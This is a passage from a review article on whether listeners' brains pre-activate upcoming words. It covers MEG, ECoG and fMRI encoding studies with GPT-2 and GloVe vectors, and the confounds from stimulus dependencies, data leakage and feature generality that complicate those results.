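The correlation is taken over all words $n$, and when $s = t$ it is the ordinary brain score. This score peaked about 300 milliseconds after a word began. Weights fitted at that point predicted earlier activity only in a narrow stretch just before the word, reaching back at most 400 milliseconds, whereas pre-onset encoding reached back one second.

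Even the overlap may not be pre-activation, since brain signals change gradually and so look similar from one moment to the next. The researchers removed from the activity before each word whatever they could predict from the activity after it. The overlap disappeared, but most of the pre-onset encoding remained. They argue that this step should have removed the pre-onset encoding if it came purely from pre-activation. That is a sound argument against pre-activation as the only source, but the step would also remove any real pre-activation, so the disappearance of the overlap doesn't show that there was none.

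eLife published the preprint with three reviews, and the first reviewer objected to the main inference. A prediction need not have the same form as the response to a heard word. The brain might represent an upcoming word abstractly, or as a set of possibilities with different probabilities, and change that into another form when the word arrives. In the reviewer's opinion, the analysis rules out only the strong hypothesis that the brain reinstates the later code early.

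Findings on words that people have already heard support this objection. Gwilliams, Marantz and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain*, found that the pattern of brain activity representing a feature of speech changes over time. They propose that this lets the brain hold several recent sounds or words at once without confusing them. Similarly, in Azizpour and colleagues' own results, weights fitted at one moment after a word transferred poorly to other moments after it. A failure to transfer therefore doesn't reliably show that the brain isn't representing a word.

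In their reply, Azizpour and colleagues accept that temporal generalisation rules out only early use of the later code, and they promise to explain this more clearly. But they argue that a second analysis is also evidence against more abstract predictions.

### Adding later words to the model

The second analysis adapts the forecast window to fast recordings. For word $n$ and distance $d$, the window joins the vectors of the current word and the next $d$ words:

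$$z^{(d)}_n = x_{n+d} \oplus x_{n+d-1} \oplus \dots \oplus x_n.$$

With a negative $d$, the window contains earlier words instead. The researchers compressed the window to 50 numbers, added it to the 50 numbers for the current word, and measured the gain in brain score at every moment around the start of the word. If the listener's brain represents the next word in advance, in any form that a linear regression can detect, adding the window should raise the brain score while the current word is beginning.

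Adding the next word raised the score only from about 250 milliseconds after the start of the current word. Words typically started 230 to 240 milliseconds apart, so the gain began when the listener heard the added word. Each later word raised the score only after another gap of that length. Adding the previous word, by contrast, raised the score immediately, and words further back raised it by less.

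The choice of recording sites doesn't seem to explain the result. Azizpour and colleagues repeated the analysis on the MEG locations where later words had helped most in the first 230 milliseconds. This selection favours finding an effect, but they saw no noticeable gain in that period. They found the same pattern in ECoG electrodes over the inferior frontal gyrus, where Caucheteux and colleagues had found especially long forecast distances. GloVe vectors gave the same result in the MEG data.

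These findings are hard to reconcile with the pre-onset encoding in the same recordings. If the vector for "York" predicts activity while the listener is hearing "New", adding it to the vector for "New" should improve the fit, particularly once the researchers have removed the overlap between the two vectors. One reason it might not is that a weak second predictor raises the combined score very little. When two sets of inputs are uncorrelated, their combined score is the square root of the sum of their squared scores. Suppose, for illustration, that the current word alone scores 0.10 and the next word alone scores 0.03. Together they would score about 0.104, a gain of 0.004, which is close to the average gain in the fMRI study.

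A gain of that size would be easy to miss in a plot, and the third reviewer complained that the preprint lacked significance tests, measures of variability and an estimate of the noise floor. Compression also makes the test less sensitive, because the current and added words share the window's 50 numbers. The result is good evidence that upcoming words don't contribute much, but weaker evidence that they contribute nothing.

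The reviewer raised two other points about the inputs. First, GPT-2 saw only the last 50 tokens at each word, which may be too few for the long-range predictions that the fMRI study reported. In Goldstein and colleagues' guessing experiment, GPT-2's agreement with people kept improving until it had about 100 words of context. Second, the researchers left out every word that GPT-2 splits into several tokens, which may have favoured short, common words over words with more meaning. This probably matters less, because they still used 80,472 words, compared with the 85,719 that Schönmann and colleagues had from the same recordings when they kept those words.

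Azizpour and colleagues agreed to use longer contexts, include the missing words, and add significance tests, error bars and noise estimates. They expect the main findings to hold. eLife labels the preprint "Not revised", so it contains none of these changes.

### Why fMRI gave a different answer

The slowness of fMRI may be enough to explain the conflict, because each scan blends in the listener's responses to later words. Blurring the MEG recordings in the same way might well make later words improve the fit, even if the listener did not anticipate them. Azizpour and colleagues did not run that simulation, but it would be a useful test.

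They offer a different account, in which MEG and ECoG mostly follow individual words as the brain processes them, while fMRI reflects meaning that builds up over longer stretches. Combining GPT-2's vectors within each 1.5-second scan would also bring them closer to the meaning of a whole sentence. The fMRI result might then come from anticipating the general content of what follows rather than particular words.

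They overstate how much speech a scan contains, giving about eight words when the scans in the fMRI study covered about four. Even at the typical spacing of words in the MEG stories, a scan would cover only about six. Four words seldom make up a sentence, so this part of the explanation is less convincing than the part about the slow blood response.

The account also fits poorly with their reply to the reviewers. If fMRI picks up anticipation of general content, then listeners do predict in some form, but they say in the reply that their two analyses together suggest a broader lack of pre-activation. An earlier version, which used only the MEG data, was more tentative. According to the survey *Bridging neuroscience and AI*, that version concluded that the early signals might not reflect prediction and could come from correlations between nearby words.

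Azizpour and colleagues interpret the benefit of past words as postdiction, meaning that the brain holds on to earlier words and refines its interpretation of them as more speech arrives. The third reviewer found this unconvincing because listeners often recognise a word only near its end, so they should still be processing it when the next word starts. The researchers reply that including the word before the previous one improves the fit further. If that holds up, the brain keeps information about a word for at least two words, but this would not show that it reinterprets the word.

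### Responses after the word

Researchers have also looked for prediction in how the brain responds to a word once it arrives. In *A hierarchy of linguistic predictions during natural language comprehension*, Heilbron, Armeni and colleagues (2022) used EEG from 19 people, who each listened to an audiobook for an hour, and MEG from three others, who were each recorded for nine hours. They used GPT-2 only to calculate how expected each word was.

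The study compared three regression models. The first assumed that listeners don't predict upcoming words, and used word frequency, sound and a measure of how hard a word is to fit into its context. The second added surprisal, which measures how improbable a word is in its context, but only where the context strongly favours one continuation, as if listeners made occasional all-or-nothing guesses. The third included surprisal for every word, and it predicted brain activity best across the EEG group and in each MEG listener.

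If listeners guessed a word and were either right or wrong, the average brain response would fall in a straight line as the word's probability rose. Surprisal is logarithmic, so a drop in probability from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as a drop from 0.8 to 0.4. The recordings fitted the logarithmic relationship better, and the effect covered a wide range of words, including function words such as "the". This suggests that listeners have graded expectations about many possible words rather than a single guess. The response to surprising words was strongest about 400 milliseconds after they began.

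Heilbron and colleagues then measured separately how unexpected each word's grammatical category, meaning and individual speech sounds were. Each measure explained some brain activity that the others did not, in partly different areas, although in one MEG listener the effect for sounds was only marginally significant. Expectations about words also influenced expectations about the sounds within them.

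These results make it likely that listeners are sensitive to fine differences in how predictable a word is, but a response after a word is indirect evidence that they predicted it beforehand. Schönmann and colleagues point out that the response might instead reflect the effort of fitting an unexpected word into the sentence, and that researchers originally proposed surprisal as a measure of that kind of difficulty. Heilbron and colleagues included a measure of this effort in all three models, so the effort can't explain the whole effect unless their measure was poor. Surprisal also concerns only the next word, so a listener who never looked beyond "York" while hearing "New" could produce all of these responses.

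## Other explanations for the match between models and brains

Brain responses after a word are only indirect evidence of prediction, so activity from before the word attracted much interest. But a word's vector can fit that earlier activity even if the listener anticipates nothing, because neighbouring words in a story tend to go together and the brain responds to each word as it arrives. Schönmann and colleagues argue that these stimulus dependencies can fully account for pre-onset encoding, including in the podcast study by Goldstein and colleagues.

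### How a later word can fit an earlier response

Suppose someone hears "New York". To keep the arithmetic simple, let a single number $x$ represent each word, and let $y_{\text{New}}$ be the brain's response to "New", with all three quantities scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose also that the brain responds only to the word it is hearing:

$$y_{\text{New}} = 0.15\,x_{\text{New}} + e, \qquad x_{\text{York}} = 0.5\,x_{\text{New}} + u.$$

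Here $e$ is everything else in the recording, and $u$ is whatever "New" does not determine about "York". If $e$ and $u$ have no relation to each other or to $x_{\text{New}}$, then

$$\text{corr}(x_{\text{York}},\, y_{\text{New}}) = 0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.075.$$

The vector for "York" fits the response to "New" half as well as the vector for "New" does, even though the brain has not predicted "York". The 0.5 is only an illustration, but 0.15 is the peak score for GloVe vectors in one of the three people who listened to Sherlock Holmes.

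If each word has the same link to its immediate neighbour and no others, the fit drops to about 0.038 one word further back and to 0.019 one word before that. Plotted over time, these values rise towards the start of the word, as they would if the listener's anticipation were building. They would also be statistically significant in a long recording. With the 85,719 words in the Sherlock Holmes data, chance correlations between independent values are typically only about 0.003.

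In this example, prediction would appear as a relation between $e$ and $u$. If the listener had guessed "York" from "Madison Square Garden", the recording at "New" would contain something specific to "York", and the fit would exceed 0.075. But the fit would also exceed 0.075 without any prediction if the brain were still processing "Garden" while hearing "New", because "Garden" has its own link to "York".

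The simple case explains pre-onset encoding better than it explains the forecast window of Caucheteux and colleagues. In this case, adding $x_{\text{York}}$ to a regression that already has $x_{\text{New}}$ doesn't improve the fit. A later word can improve the fit without any prediction only if the current word's vector misses part of what the brain is responding to and the later word helps fill it in.

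### Systems that cannot predict

Schönmann and colleagues tested whether the stimulus alone could produce the apparent signs of prediction. They repeated the MEG analysis with passive control systems in place of the brain, which record the stimulus but cannot predict what comes next. They looked for the two signs earlier studies had found in the brain: a word's vector fits activity from before the word, and it fits better when the word is predictable.

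In one control system, the researchers replaced the brain signal with word vectors for 8,622 words of the Sherlock Holmes stories. At each moment from two seconds before a word to two seconds after it, they used the vector of whichever word the speaker was saying. For "methods" in "You know my methods, Watson", the regression predicted the vectors of "You", "know" and "my" from the vector of "methods". GPT-2 predicts the next word, so its states are not a passive system, and the test relies on GloVe and on random vectors that encode only which word it is. Both kinds of vector predicted earlier vectors better than chance, and GloVe did so more accurately when the later word was predictable.

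The other control system was the sound of the speech. It is closer to a brain recording, since a listener's brain must represent the sound in some form and the regression has to map word vectors to a different kind of signal. Schönmann and colleagues reduced the sound of each word to nine numbers, the energy in eight frequency bands and the overall loudness, and used each word's vector to predict the sounds of earlier words. This worked better than chance in both MEG datasets and in the podcast. In the natural speech, it also worked better when the later word was predictable. For the podcast, the researchers made that comparison on subsets balanced for part of speech, because 52% of the words before predictable words were content words, against 45% of those before unpredictable ones.

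Speech is an imperfect control. A speaker who says "New York" knows what comes next, so the sound of "New" may contain traces of "York", both because neighbouring sounds blend and because the speaker may pronounce "New" differently. But these traces aren't evidence that the listener predicts "York", since the listener's brain would register them simply by hearing "New".

The second MEG dataset used computer-generated speech, designed to reduce such blending. Neither the sound nor the listeners' brain recordings showed an advantage for predictable words. Schönmann and colleagues see this match as support for their explanation. It is suggestive, but this dataset had less than a tenth as many words per listener, and the acoustic measurements were poorer because the researchers did not know when each word ended. The word vectors for the same stories did show the advantage, so links in the text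 don't automatically appear in a brain recording.

### Why removing the neighbours is not enough

Schönmann and colleagues took the methods Goldstein and colleagues had used to try to rule out stimulus dependencies and tested them on the control systems. One method is to drop repeated pairs of adjacent words, such as "Sherlock Holmes". This cut the Sherlock Holmes data from 85,719 words to 43,670 and the podcast from 5,136 to 4,110, but random vectors still predicted the sounds of earlier words.

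Another remedy is residualisation. The researchers fit a regression that predicts each word's vector from the previous word's vector, subtract the prediction, and keep the remainder. In the worked case this would solve the problem completely, because subtracting $0.5\,x_{\text{New}}$ from $x_{\text{York}}$ leaves $u$, which is unrelated to the response to "New". Residualisation also worked when the word vectors themselves served as the control system, because later vectors could no longer predict earlier ones.

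With speech sounds, residualisation weakened the fit to earlier sounds but did not remove it, and in natural speech the fit was still better before predictable words. This is because what remains of a word's vector still identifies the word. In a book about Sherlock Holmes, the regression can learn that the remainder for "Holmes" tends to follow the sound of "Sherlock", whether or not the vector for "Sherlock" contains anything about that sound. Residualisation removes a link between two vectors, but the words are still linked in the speech and in any brain that registers it.

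Azizpour and colleagues removed the influence of eight previous words, whereas Schönmann and colleagues tested removing only one. But each vector still identifies its own word after the influence of more neighbours is removed, so the same objection probably applies. It also applies to decoding, because a network that identifies the next word from current brain activity can exploit the same links between words, and a more powerful network may find subtler links.

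### A benchmark for prediction

Schönmann and colleagues object to treating pre-onset encoding as direct evidence that listeners pre-activate words. For example, word vectors fitted the brain activity of one of their MEG listeners better before words than after them, but it would be odd to conclude that this person predicted the story without processing it. They don't claim to have settled whether listeners pre-activate words, and they cite a large body of work on reading times and on responses after words that suggests the brain does predict language.

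One proposal is that pre-onset encoding should count as evidence of prediction only if it exceeds the fit to a passive control system. The existing recordings do not meet this standard. In the podcast, word vectors correlated more strongly with earlier sounds than they were reported to correlate with the patients' brain activity.

Failing this test is weak evidence against prediction, though, because a sound file has almost no measurement noise and a brain recording has a lot. If the words account for 4% of the variance in an electrode's signal, even a perfect model of that part would correlate with the signal at only 0.2. A listener could therefore anticipate words even if their brain recording scored lower than the sound. Schönmann and colleagues acknowledge that MEG is noisy and suggest that ECoG might do better.

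Passing this test would not be conclusive either, because nine acoustic numbers leave out most of what a listener takes from a word, including its meaning. A brain that only remembered what it had heard could carry more information about the next word than those numbers do. A fair baseline would have to include everything the brain might retain about past words.

The comparison also has a problem in principle, because a listener who doesn't already know the story can predict the next word only from the words so far and general knowledge of language and the world. Processing can make information about the next word easier to read, but it can't add any that the earlier words did not contain. Brain activity can therefore exceed the benchmark only because the baseline leaves out some of what came before, or because a simple regression reads the brain's version more easily. Schönmann and colleagues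 also suggest selecting passages in which the stimulus does not allow a later word to fit earlier activity, or using less natural speech with tighter controls. Both options avoid comparing a noisy signal with a clean one.

### Leakage, timing and position

Stimulus dependencies are a property of language, so they remain when researchers test an encoding model on a new story. Some brain scores have a more basic flaw because the test data are not really new. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues re-examined the three datasets that Martin Schrimpf and colleagues had used in an influential 2021 comparison of 43 models. Schrimpf's team had found that GPT2-XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, fitted the brain recordings best, and that models with better next-word prediction had higher brain scores. They interpreted this as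 evidence that prediction shapes how the brain processes language.

In the main dataset, people in an fMRI scanner read passages of three or four sentences, with one brain measurement per sentence. The earlier analyses split the sentences at random between fitting and test data, so a test sentence could come from the same passage as sentences used for fitting. This lets information leak between neighbouring scans. To see how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that used no linguistic information. It gave each sentence a vector similar to those of its neighbours in the passage and unrelated to those in other passages.

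With random splits, this model predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. To measure how much of GPT2-XL's success a simpler model $M$ accounts for, the researchers computed

$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{R^2_{M+\text{GPT}} - R^2_{M}}{R^2_{\text{GPT}}},$$

where $R^2$ is the share of variance explained on test data. If GPT2-XL adds nothing to $M$, $\Omega$ is 100%. The model without language accounted for 81.5% of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other. When the researchers kept whole passages apart, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers nearly reversed, and the middle layers fitted best instead of the first and last.

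The fit was smaller but still real when passages were kept apart, and Feghhi and colleagues investigated what explained it. The table shows the share of GPT2-XL's explained variance that simple features accounted for as the researchers added them one group at a time.

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus a fixed vector for each content word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
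| Plus separate vectors for different senses of a word | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Plus the sentence's grammatical structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Feghhi and colleagues used small datasets of short passages, isolated sentences and a few stories, and they note that context may matter more when there are many hours of data per person. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to more models. When the training and test data were properly split, transformers trained on next-word prediction no longer had a consistent advantage over transformers that see the words on both sides, or over recurrent networks, an older design. This removes one argument that prediction explains the match between models and brains. Models that use context still fit the brain data better than fixed word vectors in all three datasets.

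The leakage problem does not affect the fMRI forecast study, which tested its models on contiguous stretches of data. *Open reviews* lists the podcast study among those that did the same, although other accounts describe a random split of its words. The reviewer, a co-author of the podcast study, warns against judging the whole field by this correction. For example, the link between a model's next-word prediction and its fit to brain data has also appeared in much larger samples, of 100 people with fMRI and 95 with MEG.

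Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied much stricter controls to recordings that include the podcast ECoG data. To count as aligned, a model had to beat simple baselines and the best of several altered versions of its own features, such as versions shifted in time or with shuffled words. It also had to reproduce the pattern of relations between brain sites, show effects specific to particular linguistic features, and come close to the agreement between brain recordings. None of the 146 combinations Jia assessed passed. Looser rules would have produced many positive results, since models beat the simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons of predictive accuracy. In all 196, however, they lost to the best altered version.

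This analysis is weaker evidence against alignment than it sounds. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive correlation with brain activity, so the analysis mostly failed to reproduce the basic fit that other groups find in such recordings. Comparing a model with the best of several controls also puts the model at a disadvantage when all the scores are close to zero, because one of the controls will often score higher by chance. Some controls, such as features with their layer labels swapped, still contain linguistic information, and Jia acknowledges that severe controls can absorb genuine language-related signal. The largest model tested had only 1.7 billion parameters. However, the analysis did detect word timing, sound and a simulated signal. It is a good argument for demanding controls, but it provides little evidence about what a current model has in common with the brain.

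### Useful features without a shared goal

Even a sound correlation between next-word prediction and brain fit does not show what causes it. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, tested another explanation with fMRI recordings of five people who each heard about five hours of podcast stories. They took 97 sets of features from word vectors, language models, translation systems and models that label grammar or names. For each set, they measured how well it predicted brain activity and how well a linear regression could predict the next word from it. The two measures correlated at 0.847, in agreement with earlier studies.

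They then measured how general each set of features was. They compressed the text's word vectors into 20 numbers chosen to reproduce that set, and scored how well those numbers could reproduce the other sets. This generality score had a correlation of 0.864 with brain fit, not significantly different from the correlation for next-word prediction. A good brain score could therefore come from features that are useful for many language tasks, and next-word prediction may be just one way to learn them.

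Antonello and Huth repeated the comparison with a translation task to show how little such correlations reveal about the brain's goals. They scored each set of features on how well it could reproduce features from an English-to-German translation model, and these scores had a correlation of 0.780 with brain fit. None of the listeners spoke fluent German, so the correlation is not good evidence that they were translating the stories into German.

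Antonello and Huth also compared layers within GPT-2. If the brain represents predictions of the next word, the layers that best predict the next word should also best fit brain activity, at least somewhere in the cortex. Next-word prediction improved almost all the way up the network, but brain fit peaked 60 to 80% of the way up and then fell sharply. They then fitted one regression with layer 9 of the small GPT-2, one with layer 12 (the last) and one with both. Layer 12 explained no significant variance anywhere beyond what layer 9 explained.

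The layer result is evidence against the idea that the brain's predictions resemble GPT-2's output, but it is weaker evidence against prediction in general. Layer 9 already contains much of the information GPT-2 uses to choose the next word. The last layer puts that information into a form suited to picking a token from a vocabulary, which a brain does not need to do. Pal and colleagues decoded later tokens best from the middle layers of GPT-J, so if listeners anticipate general content some way ahead, a middle layer might match their brain activity better.

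Antonello and Huth anticipate a similar objection. They find it plausible that the brain predicts concepts instead of words, but argue that the theory must then be stated precisely enough for an experiment to refute it. They also stress that their results are not evidence against predictive coding, and that fMRI may be too slow or too coarse to detect it.

Later work gives mixed support to the idea of general features. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* uses fMRI recordings of 112 people who heard *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. If prediction explained the brain scores, surprisal should follow their rise and fall across layers, but it did not. Transformer features also did not consistently fit better than fixed word vectors, whereas Hadidi and colleagues found a consistent advantage for context.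 One possible reason for the difference is that the cross-lingual study averaged the signal over 416 brain regions, which may hide finer differences between models.

Another approach is to ask which words a model relies on. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) used fMRI data from eight people reading a chapter of Harry Potter. For five models with one to two billion parameters, they estimated how much each word in the context contributed to predicting brain activity and how much it contributed to predicting the next word. They took the most important words for each task and divided the number of words in both sets by the number in either set. For the top few words, this overlap was only about 0.1 to 0.2, though still well above chance.

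Next-word prediction relied more on words that carried grammatical cues, while the fit to the brain relied more on meaning and story content, such as characters, emotions and actions. Proietti and colleagues found the same low overlap in a second fMRI dataset. This is good evidence that a regression on brain activity and a model's output layer use different parts of the same state. But some of the difference may come from the measurements, because predicting the next word is a local task and an fMRI signal combines responses to many words over several seconds. Repeating the analysis with fewer scans per prediction gave similar results, though even a single scan covered four words. The test also covered only the next word, so it does not rule out that the brain anticipates the content of what follows.

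### Which system is predicting?

When a word's vector fits brain activity recorded before the word is heard, the prediction may come from the listener, the regression, or the language model that supplied the vector. Using static or random vectors rules out the language model but not the regression, which can find links between words as easily as a listener can, as the tests on speech sounds showed.

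When GPT-J processes a phrase like "Madison Square Garden is located in", its state at "in" often already contains enough information for Pal and colleagues' methods to recover "York". If that state fits a listener's brain activity at "in", the part that helps to identify "York" may contribute to the fit. But GPT-J derived that part from "Madison Square Garden", which the listener also heard. The listener may have anticipated "York", or may only have been thinking of the building and of Manhattan. Those ideas are also clues to "York", so a regression would show much the same match in both cases.

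In *Language Models*, a 2026 commentary on the study by Schönmann and colleagues, Antonello makes the same connection, noting that Goldstein and colleagues used vectors from a language model that can implicitly encode future words, unlike the random vectors and sounds in the control tests. Antonello describes two possible explanations for pre-onset encoding. When a listener hears "what's in a", the brain may compute "name" and represent it before it is spoken. In the other explanation, which Antonello calls a mirage, the brain represents only the words so far, and their features overlap with those of "name" enough for a regression to link them.

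Information in the brain may help to identify the next word because the brain computed it for that purpose, or because it computed something else that happens to be useful. Antonello and Huth come close to this distinction when they discuss the gain from adding future words to an encoding model. The same uncertainty arises inside language models, as the question of pre-caching versus breadcrumbs, but there researchers can change the training or edit a hidden state to tell the two apart. Antonello recommends that neuroscientists also add experiments that can test causes, because fitting vectors to recordings is still correlational.
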